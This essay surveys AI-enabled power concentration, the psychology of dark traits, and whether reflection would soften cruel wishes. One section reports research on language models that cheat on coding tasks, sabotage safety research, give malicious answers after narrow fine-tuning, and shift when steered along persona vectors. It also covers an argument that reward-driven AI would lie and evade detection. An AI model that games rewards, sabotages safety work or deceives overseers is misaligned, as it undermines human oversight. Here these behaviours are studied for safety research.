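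These figures combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about finer details. Breaking a route into steps helps people see where they disagree, but it adds no evidence, and small errors can multiply. If a route has three steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have, the route's probability is 12.5%. At 40% per step it would be 6.4%, and at 60% it would be 21.6%, more than three times as high. Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 60% chance for events without precedent, so the author reasonably describes the ranges as wide. The 23% is best read as one researcher's opinion that such an outcome is far from certain but also far from negligible.

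The threshold of 25 people also covers very different situations. A single ruler would have no equals to oppose them, while members of a council of 24 might be able to restrain a cruel colleague.

### Why power might stay dispersed

Power is still spread fairly widely today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, over two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company accounts for as much as 1%. Anyone who tried to control the future would face many opponents with money, weapons and good reason to resist. But 80,000 Hours worries that a leading AI project could overcome them with millions of superintelligent systems that think many times faster than people.

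Whether one person could steer powerful AI through a company depends a lot on how far ahead that company is. The leading companies are close together now, and may stay close if AI research continues to need scarce chips and slow experiments that even a brilliant AI can't skip. A leading company's advantage would then be closer to a factor of 1.2 than a factor of 8. Models that anyone can download also spread capabilities more widely, although running them at scale takes chips and data centres that few organisations own. But competition between companies does little to restrain a head of government who can give orders to all of them.

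Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. They mostly happened outside mature democracies, which is somewhat reassuring, but he argues that armed forces that depend on AI will have new weaknesses, so the old pattern may not hold.

AI could also strengthen ordinary citizens. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use AI agents to check what politicians say against the evidence and their earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise. He also describes a bad scenario that resembles the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. Better information helps citizens only while they have some way to act on it. Proof that a minister lied can help voters remove him in a fair election, but it is of little use against a ruler who doesn't need votes, taxes or soldiers.

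### What a malevolent person would need

In *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, Buhler (2023) asks what would have to happen for someone with malevolent preferences to cause an existential catastrophe through artificial general intelligence. By malevolent preferences he means, for example, valuing punishment, conflict, destruction or death for its own sake. He excludes goals that would lead to disaster only as a side effect, such as wanting as many paperclips as possible.

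A malevolent person's values could steer artificial general intelligence only if humanity develops it and he aligns such a system with those values. He could do this in his own project, which would have to keep up with the leading laboratory, honestly or by using stolen information, and produce a system that no other AI could immediately overpower. Otherwise he would need control over the leading laboratory's system. He might have that control legitimately, as a decisive employee or as part of a political institution with power over the laboratory, or gain it through an outside attack.

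Buhler also considers people whose preferences are nasty but not catastrophic in themselves. Those preferences could become worse if an AI worked out what the person would want after ideal reflection, or if an alignment failure distorted them. The person might also attack a benevolent system to make it pursue the opposite of its original goals, rather than try to give an AI his own values. Buhler suggests that much the same conditions apply to conflict between AI systems, except that the dangerous preferences there are ones that make conflict more likely, such as spite or an unwillingness to forgive.

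He assigns no probabilities, but the breakdown shows that some people would face far fewer obstacles than others. An outsider has to obtain the technology, keep up with better-funded rivals and survive their response. A president or senior employee with legitimate authority over the leading system can skip most of these steps, so even perfect security against hackers wouldn't stop them. This fits the judgment in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that heads of government account for most of the risk.

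Buhler's breakdown takes the person's preferences as given, but power may change them. In the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, power made participants more selfish. A person could conceivably meet all the other conditions before becoming malevolent.

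## Could an AI with humanlike drives turn out like a psychopath?

An AI with humanlike drives could probably turn out like a psychopath, because some humans do. Psychopathic people can be intelligent, speak fluently and hold a job without caring what happens to anyone else. An AI that resembled a human mind in most respects might end up the same way, even if nobody malevolent ever controlled it. This worry applies most directly to a hypothetical AI that learns from rewards, as animals do. Today's language models learn largely from human text, and they can become malicious in a different way.

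### Giving an AI social drives

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, works on AI that would learn the way the brain does. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and several other areas start out knowing almost nothing and learn over a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, which make food rewarding and pain unpleasant and so determine what the rest of the brain learns to want. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this account as a guide for alignment research.

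Programmers would choose an AI's rewards. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that they would get a ruthless system by default. An AI that could run a company for years would need a way to find effective actions, and one way is to search for whatever brings about the outcomes it wants. Such a system would lie whenever lying works. If programmers penalised lies, it would learn to avoid getting caught. If they rewarded it for making people happy, it might drug those people.

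Humans mostly avoid this because they have social instincts. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the rewards behind these instincts into four groups:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you enjoy their happiness and suffer from their pain | Approval: you enjoy being liked and admired |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation: you enjoy picking a fight |

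He suspects that one small circuit produces all four, but nobody has identified the neurons.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he proposes giving AI something like sympathy and the wish for approval, and leaving out the two rewards for hurting enemies. An AI without spite could still stop a bully, because it would care about the victims. It would need both friendly drives, since sympathy alone might lead it to strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. The wish for approval makes people respect one another's preferences. Because people constantly imagine how they look to others, it also makes them take pride in being honest or kind, which can influence how they act even when nobody is watching.

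Byrnes sees several ways for this to go wrong. The AI might not recognise humans as the kind of thing that deserves sympathy, or it might waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A superintelligence that craved admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. Honesty may also depend on some chance of getting caught, which would vanish once the AI was far cleverer than everyone else. He therefore hopes to build honesty on a dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. His favourite version of the plan is an AI that works out humanity's options and explains them. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less.

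Others doubt that a safe AI needs humanlike motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. On that view, a very alien AI is good enough if it never takes an opportunity to seize power. The essay acknowledges that this leaves several standard worries unanswered, such as an AI finding a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid.

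### Psychopathy as a test case

If people care about others because of their social drives, someone with ordinary intelligence but weak social drives should grow up callous. Byrnes thinks this happens in the best-known form of sociopathy, his word for much the same thing as psychopathy. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he suggests that the root cause is low physiological arousal, meaning the body reacts weakly to events. In his theory, arousal multiplies the social rewards but not most others, so a sociopath enjoys dinner as much as anyone but barely feels a friend's distress.

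A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how low arousal could change what a child learns. Suppose two boys learn equally well, but one has normal arousal and the other has a fifth of that. Each gets 4 units of pleasure from taking a friend's toy. The friend's distress is worth −10 units to the boy with normal arousal, so his total is −6 and he learns not to do it. The distress is worth only −2 to the other boy, so his total is +2 and he learns that taking toys is a good idea.

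The same scheme gives a rough account of other dark traits. If a boy's brain treats another child as an enemy, the other child's distress counts as +10, which looks more like sadism. Byrnes also speculates that narcissistic personality disorder comes from an unusually strong reaction to other people's attention. An AI with humanlike drives could thus go wrong if one of those drives is too strong or too weak.

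But the theory doesn't fully fit the evidence. If low arousal weakens all four social rewards, psychopathic people should get little pleasure from their enemies' suffering, yet people who score high on psychopathy tend to score high on sadism too. Some evidence links low arousal to violence. Antti Latvala and colleagues (2015) followed about 710,000 Swedish men and found that those with the lowest resting heart rates at conscription were 39% more likely to be convicted of a violent crime than those with the highest. However, they didn't measure callousness.

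It is also doubtful that psychopathic people learn normally. In a 1986 experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson, psychopathic prisoners were worse than other prisoners at learning which responses would cost them money. Some of their callousness might therefore come from faulty learning, which would make them a worse test of what happens when only the drives differ.

### Genes and childhood

Studies of twins suggest that genes account for much of the variation in dark traits. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so researchers can make a rough estimate of heritability by doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations on a trait. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins at 0.3, genes account for about 60% of the variation. Philip Vernon and colleagues (2008) studied 139 pairs of adult twins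 and estimated heritability at 64% for psychopathy, 59% for narcissism and 31% for Machiavellianism. Of the three traits, only Machiavellianism was much affected by the family environment that twins share.

The pattern appears in childhood. Psychologists call children callous-unemotional if they show little guilt, little concern for others' feelings and shallow emotions. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins to estimate that extreme callous-unemotional traits are 67% heritable. Among children with serious behaviour problems, genes explained 81% of the problems in those who were also callous-unemotional, but only 30% in those who weren't.

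Rachael Bedford and colleagues (2015) found that five-week-old babies who preferred to track a red ball rather than a face had somewhat higher callous-unemotional scores at two and a half. This fits Byrnes's view that an AI would need an innate inclination to pay attention to people, because it can't develop sympathy for someone it ignores.

Genes alone don't determine whether a child becomes callous, though. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adoptive families. Children whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, although they had little or no contact with those mothers. But the link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned some children in orphanages to foster families. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) found that the boys in this group were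 less callous at about 12 than the boys assigned to stay in institutions. Many callous children also change. Donald Lynam and colleagues (2007) found a correlation of only 0.31 between psychopathy scores at 13 and at 24.

### Why evolution kept such traits

The best-known explanation is that cheaters have an advantage as long as few people cheat. When nearly everyone is trusting, a charming liar finds plenty of victims, but as liars multiply, people become suspicious and the advantage disappears. Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that this kept a small number of sociopaths in the population.

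This probably wouldn't have worked in a small band, where people knew one another for life. The anthropologist Jane Murphy reported in 1976 that Yupik people in Alaska had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, cheats and steals. One of them told her that in the past, somebody would have pushed such a man off the ice.

Psychopathy could instead be an unlucky extreme of traits that are useful in moderation. Fearlessness helps a hunter, and limited sympathy keeps people from giving everything away. If hundreds of genes affect these traits, a few children will inherit an unfortunate combination even if psychopathy itself was never an advantage. Genetic studies fit this explanation better than the idea of a single gene for psychopathy. Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) searched the genomes of over 85,000 people for variants linked to antisocial behaviour, and the clearest result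 was a single variant with a tiny effect.

If the second explanation is right, engineers who copied human drives would also have to copy the balance between them. A small error in that balance might be harmless, but the engineers wouldn't know in advance how large an error would cause harm.

### From people to machines

The human evidence is strong that intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for others, but much weaker that adding the right drives to an AI would produce that concern. Heritability describes why people in a particular population differ, and nearly all of them have human bodies, years of childhood and other people they depend on. A gene that makes a child kinder under those conditions might do nothing useful in a machine that has no childhood and can copy itself. The Romanian results also suggest that the right drives may not be enough, because those children presumably had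 normal human drives on average, and a bad environment still made some of them callous.

Byrnes accepts much of this. He warns against copying human instincts slavishly and wants to work out how differences in innate drives lead to different adult personalities. Until someone does, psychopathy is good evidence of one way an AI with humanlike drives could go wrong, but it isn't enough to know how to build one that turns out well.

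### Language models and emergent misalignment

Byrnes doesn't expect language models that imitate people to be ruthless by default, since most of the people they imitate aren't. But he expects them to become ruthless if developers make them rely much more on finding whatever actions get results. A commenter on his essay objected that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, is already a growing part of their training, and that a model that starts by imitating people might keep humanlike goals.

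Human text also contains many villains, and surprisingly little training can make a model act like one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect practically disappeared when the training examples kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a security class.

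A likely explanation is that the model learned what sort of character would write such code. An OpenAI team led by Miles Wang found an internal feature in GPT-4o that was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters, and that controlled much of the malicious behaviour. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo the damage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then sabotaged safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

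The models already had the material for a malicious character, and the training made that character more likely to appear. This is very different from Byrnes's account of psychopathy, because the training didn't weaken an innate drive.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for such characters inside two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers told each model to be evil and recorded its average activations while it answered a set of questions, then did the same after telling it to be good. The difference is the persona vector:

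v = (average activations when evil) − (average activations when good).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations made the model talk about manipulating people and making them suffer, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The researchers did the same for sycophancy and for making up facts. When they trained the models on flawed data, the shift along each vector predicted how strongly the model would show the trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Adding the vector during training also made the models less likely to acquire the trait, apparently because they no longer had to change to fit the data.

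Developers could therefore detect some bad changes before releasing a model. But the "evil" vector comes from a model told to be evil, so it may mostly capture how villains talk. Subtler callousness, such as not mentioning a risk to a third party, could correspond to a different vector.

### Models trained on dark-triad questionnaires

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' tests as training data. They trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaire items with the most extreme answers, such as strongly agreeing with a Machiavellian statement. The Machiavellian set had just 36 items. They trained versions for each dark trait, for all three together and for their opposites, producing 56 models in total.

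The Machiavellian versions scored 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism on a different questionnaire, compared with 2.73 for untrained models. Their psychopathy scores also rose, from 2.16 to 3.86; the two traits are correlated in people too. Models trained on all three traits endorsed pointless harm in 44% of moral dilemmas, up from 22%, and harm for a greater good in 72%, up from 50%. Given three chances to lie for gain, they lied 1.44 times on average, up from 1.03.

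Some of these results may reflect damage to the models rather than malice. The researchers acknowledge that the training made the models worse at following instructions. A model that answered at random would endorse half of the pointless harms and tell 1.5 lies on average, which is close to what these models did. Random answers can't explain the 72% or the high questionnaire scores, so the training did push the models in a darker direction. But the evidence for lying is weak.

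The comparison with humans is also less exact than it looks. The researchers report that narcissistic AI models lied most and that lying was linked to narcissism in the 318 people they tested. But their statistical model of human narcissism predicted new cases less accurately than guessing the average would have.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without retraining it. They compared its activations when it answered as a ruthless character and as a kind one, and picked three features that differed most. These concerned manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. Strengthening these features raised the model's callousness score from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, but lowered its score for understanding other people's emotions only from 3.92 to 3.50. Psychopathic people are also often described as able to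 read feelings they don't share.

On 12 short scenarios, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage, altering the model raised its average answer from 1.38 to 2.15, where 5 is the darkest. That is still in the kinder half of the scale. Berg and Lulla report the change as an effect size of 10.6, which would be extremely large in psychology. It is so large because they divided the change by the variation between five runs of one model, whose answers were nearly the same.

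Its willingness to deceive didn't change, and Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms. That may be true, but their main deception test may not be able to detect deception. The test's result stayed the same even when they told the model to be Machiavellian, an instruction that raised its score on the scenarios to 4.83. Their moral dilemmas are also questionable as a test, because weakening the dark features, which should have made the model kinder, raised its endorsement of pointless harm from 20% to 40%.

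### Do the questionnaires measure anything stable?

Personality questionnaires measure something in AI models, since a model trained on one questionnaire gives darker answers on another. But they could just be measuring a consistent way of answering questionnaires, and a personality test is useful only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere.

Berg and Lulla's results are a good reason for doubt. Berg and Lulla also strengthened three features chosen because their labels mentioned threats, narcissism or Machiavellianism. This raised the model's self-reported dark-triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but left its answers to the scenarios practically unchanged. Even in the scenarios, the model only rated what it would do, which is closer to answering a questionnaire than to behaviour.

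Models also answer differently when they can tell that they are taking a personality test. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave several models a standard personality questionnaire, varying how many questions they asked at once. When GPT-4 got more questions at once, it rated itself as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, by more than one human standard deviation. People flatter themselves on questionnaires too, but a person still has one character that friends and colleagues can observe over the years, whereas a language model can play a kind character in one conversation and a sadistic one in the next if its instructions change.

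A low dark-triad score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A more informative test would be to give the model long tasks in which exploiting someone would help it succeed, under many different instructions and without signs that it is being tested. If the model stayed considerate throughout, that would be much stronger evidence that it had a stable character.

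## Would cruel wishes survive reflection and abundance?

Many cruel wishes would probably fade in a person who became safe, rich and well informed, but some would last. The most durable are probably those of people who believe their victims deserve to suffer. A ruler with obedient AI could have as much safety, wealth and advice as he liked, so what he did to other people would depend largely on which wishes remained.

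### Why abundance might help

Tom Davidson briefly makes the hopeful argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. People with dark traits often treat others badly because they gain from it. Someone who already rules the world and has amazing technology has less to gain, so he might behave better once his power is secure.

Much of the cruelty of past dictators fits this argument, because it helped keep people obedient. A ruler whose AI soldiers can't defect doesn't need people to fear him, and he doesn't need to rob them either.

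Abundance would also let a ruler be generous while giving up very little. Suppose AI eventually makes the world economy a million times larger, and the ruler spends 99.9% of it on himself. The remaining 0.1% is still a thousand times what the whole world produces today. With even a slight concern for other people, he would give them better lives than anyone has now, and he might run out of things to buy for himself long before he ran out of money.

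Davidson offers this only as a qualification. He leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, partly because humans can be sadistic or vengeful and an AI with alien values probably wouldn't be. Abundance doesn't remove those motives, and it makes acting on them cheaper. A medieval king who wanted to torture 10,000 people had to pay for dungeons and jailers, whereas a ruler with advanced AI would hardly notice the expense. A ruler whose power is secure may also still feel threatened. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he began the purges of the late 1930s.

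### Why reflection might help

Some hatred rests on mistakes. A ruler who wants to punish an ethnic minority for a plot might lose interest if an honest AI showed him that the plot never existed. People reject other cruel wishes on reflection even when they have the facts right. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites as a sign of how deep such impulses go. But Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it. He has the wish but doesn't reflectively endorse it, meaning that he doesn't approve of it after informed and careful thought.

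Some philosophers want humanity as a whole to think in this way. They propose a "long reflection", in which people deliberate at length about the future before taking any irreversible step, such as permanently fixing the values of the AI systems that run the world. Althaus and his co-authors consider the literal version unrealistic, but newer proposals keep the emphasis on careful moral thought.

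The obvious rule for a long reflection is to give every living person an equal say. A wide range of views makes it more likely that people will discover the moral truth, if there is one, or at least find principles that most of them can accept. Even if only a few people reach the best view, they can trade with the rest. For example, those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom could agree on a society with plenty of both.

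AI could also do some of the reflecting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought more and were more like the people they wished they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It would work well for a callous man who wishes he were kinder.

### People who don't want to change their minds

Althaus and his co-authors argue that idealising a person's wishes won't necessarily make those wishes less dangerous, because a fanatic may wish he were more devout. Someone who believes that a holy book contains the whole truth sees nothing to gain from further thought, and he may consider doubt evil. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed and then obtains superintelligent AI. To change his mind, he would have to accept that his life's work was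 a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his interests might spare him this and make the world fit his beliefs instead.

Yudkowsky once suggested that a terrorist group wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to include everyone's values. But a terrorist group could steal the technology, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming more willing to doubt its own views.

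The argument about the theocratic leader depends on how the AI idealises his values. He stays a fanatic if the AI works from what he would choose to believe, but if it works out what he would want with accurate beliefs, he loses any hatred that rests on a command God never gave. Althaus and his co-authors accept that a neutral procedure like this might work, and that some fanatics might even agree to it, since more knowledge can only vindicate someone who is right. But a fanatic who controls the AI also chooses the procedure.

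Some other people would reject it too. About 30% of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them, and over 90% of Pakistanis say religion is always right in such a conflict. Most of these people aren't fanatics, but their answers suggest learning more wouldn't change everyone's values.

### Do people with dark traits approve of them?

People with strong dark traits may be easier to change than fanatics. Althaus and his co-authors think many of them know what they are like and wish they were different, although some approve of their own sadism. Psychologists have tested parts of this, with mixed results.

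People who score high on these traits don't seem to be proud of them. PsyPost describes a study of 417 college students in which those with higher dark-triad scores rated the traits closer to neutral than other students did, but still didn't rate them as likable. *Is personality pathology ego-syntonic* found much the same among 401 people from the general community. High scorers on most harmful traits didn't like them. The psychologist Brinkley Sharpe says they "simply dislike them less".

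Mildly disliking a trait is different from wanting to change it. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments*, people with more symptoms of personality disorder were more interested in changing than others were. But they mostly wanted to be less withdrawn and less prone to negative emotions, traits that make the person who has them miserable. They saw antagonism, the trait closest to callousness, as having costs but also advantages, such as helping them stand up for themselves.

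*Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) summarises earlier research on how people want their dark traits to change. People usually want more of the traits they lack. Shy people, for example, want to be more outgoing. If dark traits bothered the people who have them, those with the highest scores should be the keenest to reduce them. But for psychopathy and narcissism, people's scores were unrelated to how they wanted the trait to change. For Machiavellianism the relation was positive, so the most manipulative people were, if anything, the most inclined to want more of it.

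In an experiment by the psychologist Nathan Hudson, 467 participants could practise small acts of kindness for about four months, such as donating money they would normally have spent on themselves. SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* reports that psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism all fell, even in people who had said they wanted more of these traits. These people had also said they wanted to become more agreeable. Hudson told Medical Xpress (2022) that they may think being willing to use others helps them reach their goals.

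So the same person can want to be more ruthless and more considerate, perhaps without noticing the conflict. Reflection would make him notice it, but he might then give up either wish. The experiment suggests that practice can make people kinder, at least by their own account, but nobody could make an all-powerful ruler do the exercises.

Some people also wouldn't see anything to correct. Dolan (2024), in *Narcissists, psychopaths, and sadists often believe they are morally superior*, reports that people with stronger dark-tetrad traits tend to consider themselves more moral than average, despite tending to behave immorally. Their callousness isn't just an impulse they would disown when calmer, because their stated values often match their traits. *Dark triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness to change values*, a PsyPost article, describes research in which people high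 in the dark triad cared more about their own status and success and tended to care less about the welfare of others.

Most of these studies left out sadism, the trait that matters most here. They also covered traits rather than wishes. A man may dislike being callous and still want his ex-wife to suffer, and no study has tested whether such wishes last after long reflection.

### Would everyone reach the same values?

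Even if everyone reflected honestly, they might not agree. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's worry that an AI with almost the right values could still create a worthless world. Two sets of values can recommend the same actions in familiar situations but completely different ones when someone with enormous power pursues each to the limit. Carlsmith asks why this shouldn't also apply to the values of two humans.

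Classical utilitarians, for example, want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Both support using anaesthetics. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Careful thought led them to these different conclusions, and neither group has made a factual mistake.

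Carlsmith applies to people a contrast that Yudkowsky draws between beliefs and values in AI. A person with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, and the failures help correct the beliefs. Nothing comparable corrects a person's basic values, so the values he ends up with may depend on where he started and on accidents along the way. It is therefore risky to assume that people's values would converge, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". It is also risky to assume that selfish desires will eventually be satisfied and leave room for kinder ones.

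Sadism is a serious problem for the view that reflection would remove cruel wishes, because a sadist already knows that pain hurts and enjoys inflicting it for that reason. He might give up his cruelty if it conflicted with something he valued more, such as being a good father. But he might instead decide that he had cared too much about his children, and stay cruel.

Carlsmith's own view is milder than the one he explores. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that turned it into paperclips. He also points out that people have never needed identical values to live together, because laws and rivals have kept any one person from controlling everyone else. The danger comes mainly from letting someone impose his values on the rest.

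### The survey about creating hell

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, even if it deters or reforms no one. Most people are retributivists to some extent, but they want limited punishments for a limited number of people. To find out how many people would accept no limit, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed their checks for attention, honesty and consistency.

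They counted a person's answers as concerning only if all three of these were true:

- The person agreed (5 or more on a 7-point scale) that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- Asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, the person chose "Forever".
- The person said that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserve unbearable pain forever.

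The researchers also replaced the statement about hell with two others and kept the remaining conditions the same:

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

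The conditions greatly reduced the share of people who qualified. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Someone who agrees with the statement but doesn't meet the other conditions may just be thinking of hell as a useful threat.

Hasty reading is a better explanation for these results than random clicking. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that some people thought they were being asked whether they were for or against evil people, and expressed their disapproval as strongly as they could. Random clicking can't explain the results because it would meet all three conditions too rarely. A person who clicked at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven, pick "Forever" one time in ten if there were ten durations to choose from, and almost always put the slider at 1% or higher. He would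 therefore meet all three conditions about 4% of the time, well below the rate in any of the countries.

The samples are a bigger weakness. The study had 1,084 participants in six countries, or about 180 per country on average, so a result of 12% could easily be off by 5 percentage points in either direction. The participants take online surveys for money. In Pakistan, only 13% of them passed the checks, and those who did may be unlike other Pakistanis. The British and American samples came mainly from one recruitment platform and the others from another. This difference could explain some of the gap between countries, and so could translation. The American participants were also unusually secular. On the main platform, 39% were atheists or agnostics, while an American sample from the other platform had about 14%, closer to the national figure. If religious people are more likely to want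 a hell, the true American rate could be higher.

The phrase "evil people" is also abstract, and respondents may have pictured a serial killer rather than a neighbour who belongs to the wrong religion. But serial killers make up far less than 1% of humanity, the share these respondents said deserves endless pain. A quarter of all participants put the figure at 7% or more.

As with the D16 statement about making some people suffer, agreeing is much easier than acting. Religious believers have a particular reason not to act, because Christianity and Islam reserve this judgment for God. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has ever proposed that people build a hell. They also point out that AI could make acting easier. If a powerful AI asks its owner what he wants and then does it, giving the order takes no more effort than filling in a questionnaire, and he never has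 to see the victims. But an owner who gave such an order in anger could cancel it the next day, unless he had made it irreversible.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about how many people would create a hell, and it can't show how many would still want one after reflection. It is better evidence that the wish isn't confined to sadists. Other people may think justice requires torture, even if they would never enjoy watching it. Support for creating hell correlated with sadism at only 0.25, and somewhat more strongly with some signs of fanaticism, such as wanting society to follow one's own principles whether or not others agree (0.37).

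### Bargaining with selfish and cruel people

A selfish ruler usually doesn't mind other people being happy, so they can offer him something in return for better treatment. Suppose he runs his economy on digital minds (software that can feel), and minds that suffer are 1% cheaper than minds that don't. Anyone who pays him slightly more than the difference can end the suffering.

If the ruler values suffering for its own sake, other people would have to offer him much more to give it up. Suppose he plans to spend 10% of his resources on torturing his enemies. They would have to offer him something he wants at least as much as everything that 10% would buy. He would also have a reason to announce even more torture and then demand something in return for cancelling it. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that people might deliberately acquire a taste for suffering to strengthen their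 position in such negotiations.

Many sadists would still accept a deal, because they also want fame, comfort or a long life. A sadist might even settle for lifelike fake victims who felt nothing, but a retributivist couldn't, because in his view justice requires the guilty person to suffer.

Fanatics are probably the hardest to bargain with. They often consider compromise a betrayal, so a higher offer can insult them more. No arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. Althaus and his co-authors add that a fanatic's threats are more credible than his promises. People he thinks deserve to die will believe his threat to kill them, but not his promise to leave them alone.

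Bargaining requires the other side to have something to offer. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a thread of replies to Carlsmith's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that selfish people obey the law and trade honestly because cheating tends to catch up with them. Another replies that a few people cooperate only while it benefits them and will betray others as soon as the situation changes. A ruler who no longer needs anyone no longer benefits from cooperating, so selfishness is reassuring only if other people keep some power or the ruler cares about them at least a little.

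The difference between selfish and cruel rulers matters most for suffering risk. If a selfish man controlled the whole universe and filled it with monuments to himself, nearly all the good the future could have held would be lost, but hardly anyone would suffer. If decent people instead controlled 99% of the universe and a fanatic filled the other 1% with people he was punishing, there would be far more happiness but also far more suffering. A selfish ruler could also cause suffering on that scale through indifference, for instance if the cheapest workers were ones that suffered. But he would have no reason to refuse slightly more expensive workers that didn't suffer if someone else paid the difference.

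## How much of the risk depends on whose values are amplified?

When fewer people direct powerful AI, the outcome depends more on their individual characters and less on faults that most people share. Nobody can say precisely how much of the total risk comes from individual character, because researchers can only guess at the numbers needed to work it out.

### Shared faults and individual differences

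Most people who can afford meat eat it without thinking much about factory farms. If nearly everyone would be just as untroubled by the suffering of digital minds, an AI that followed the wishes of all humanity would neglect those minds, and so would one that followed a single typical person. People vary much more in sadism, so the risk of amplifying a sadist's values depends on who controls the AI.

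In a simple model, each person's values have a score equal to the average for humanity plus that person's own deviation from it, and the deviations have a standard deviation of s. If an AI follows the average wishes of n people picked at random, humanity's average contributes the same amount to the score however large n is, but the typical deviation shrinks to s/√n. That is a fifth of s for 25 people and about 1/90,000 of s for eight billion.

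The shared part is uncertain too, since nobody has seen what ordinary human values would do with that much power. Call the standard deviation of this uncertainty u. The share of the total uncertainty that comes from who is in charge is then

(s²/n) / (u² + s²/n).

If u and s are equal, this is 50% for one ruler, about 4% for 25 rulers and practically zero for all of humanity. If s is twice u, it is 80% for one ruler and 14% for 25.

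Much of the risk plausibly depends on whose values AI amplifies if a single person rules, but not if the AI weighs everyone's wishes equally. Small groups are harder to judge because their members aren't a random sample of people. If it takes ruthlessness to join a council, all its members will be ruthless, and averaging their wishes won't remove the ruthlessness.

### A rough calculation

A rough estimate of the chance of a malevolent ruler multiplies two assumed probabilities. The first is the chance that very few people end up in control, estimated in Forethought's newsletter at 23% if superintelligence arrives and does what the people directing it want. The second is the chance that the decisive person is in the top 1% of the population for malevolence. That is about 2% if dark traits help people gain power only slightly, as most studies suggest, and 19% if they help much more. The result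 is about 0.5% (0.23 × 0.02) in the mild case and about 4% (0.23 × 0.19) in the severe one.

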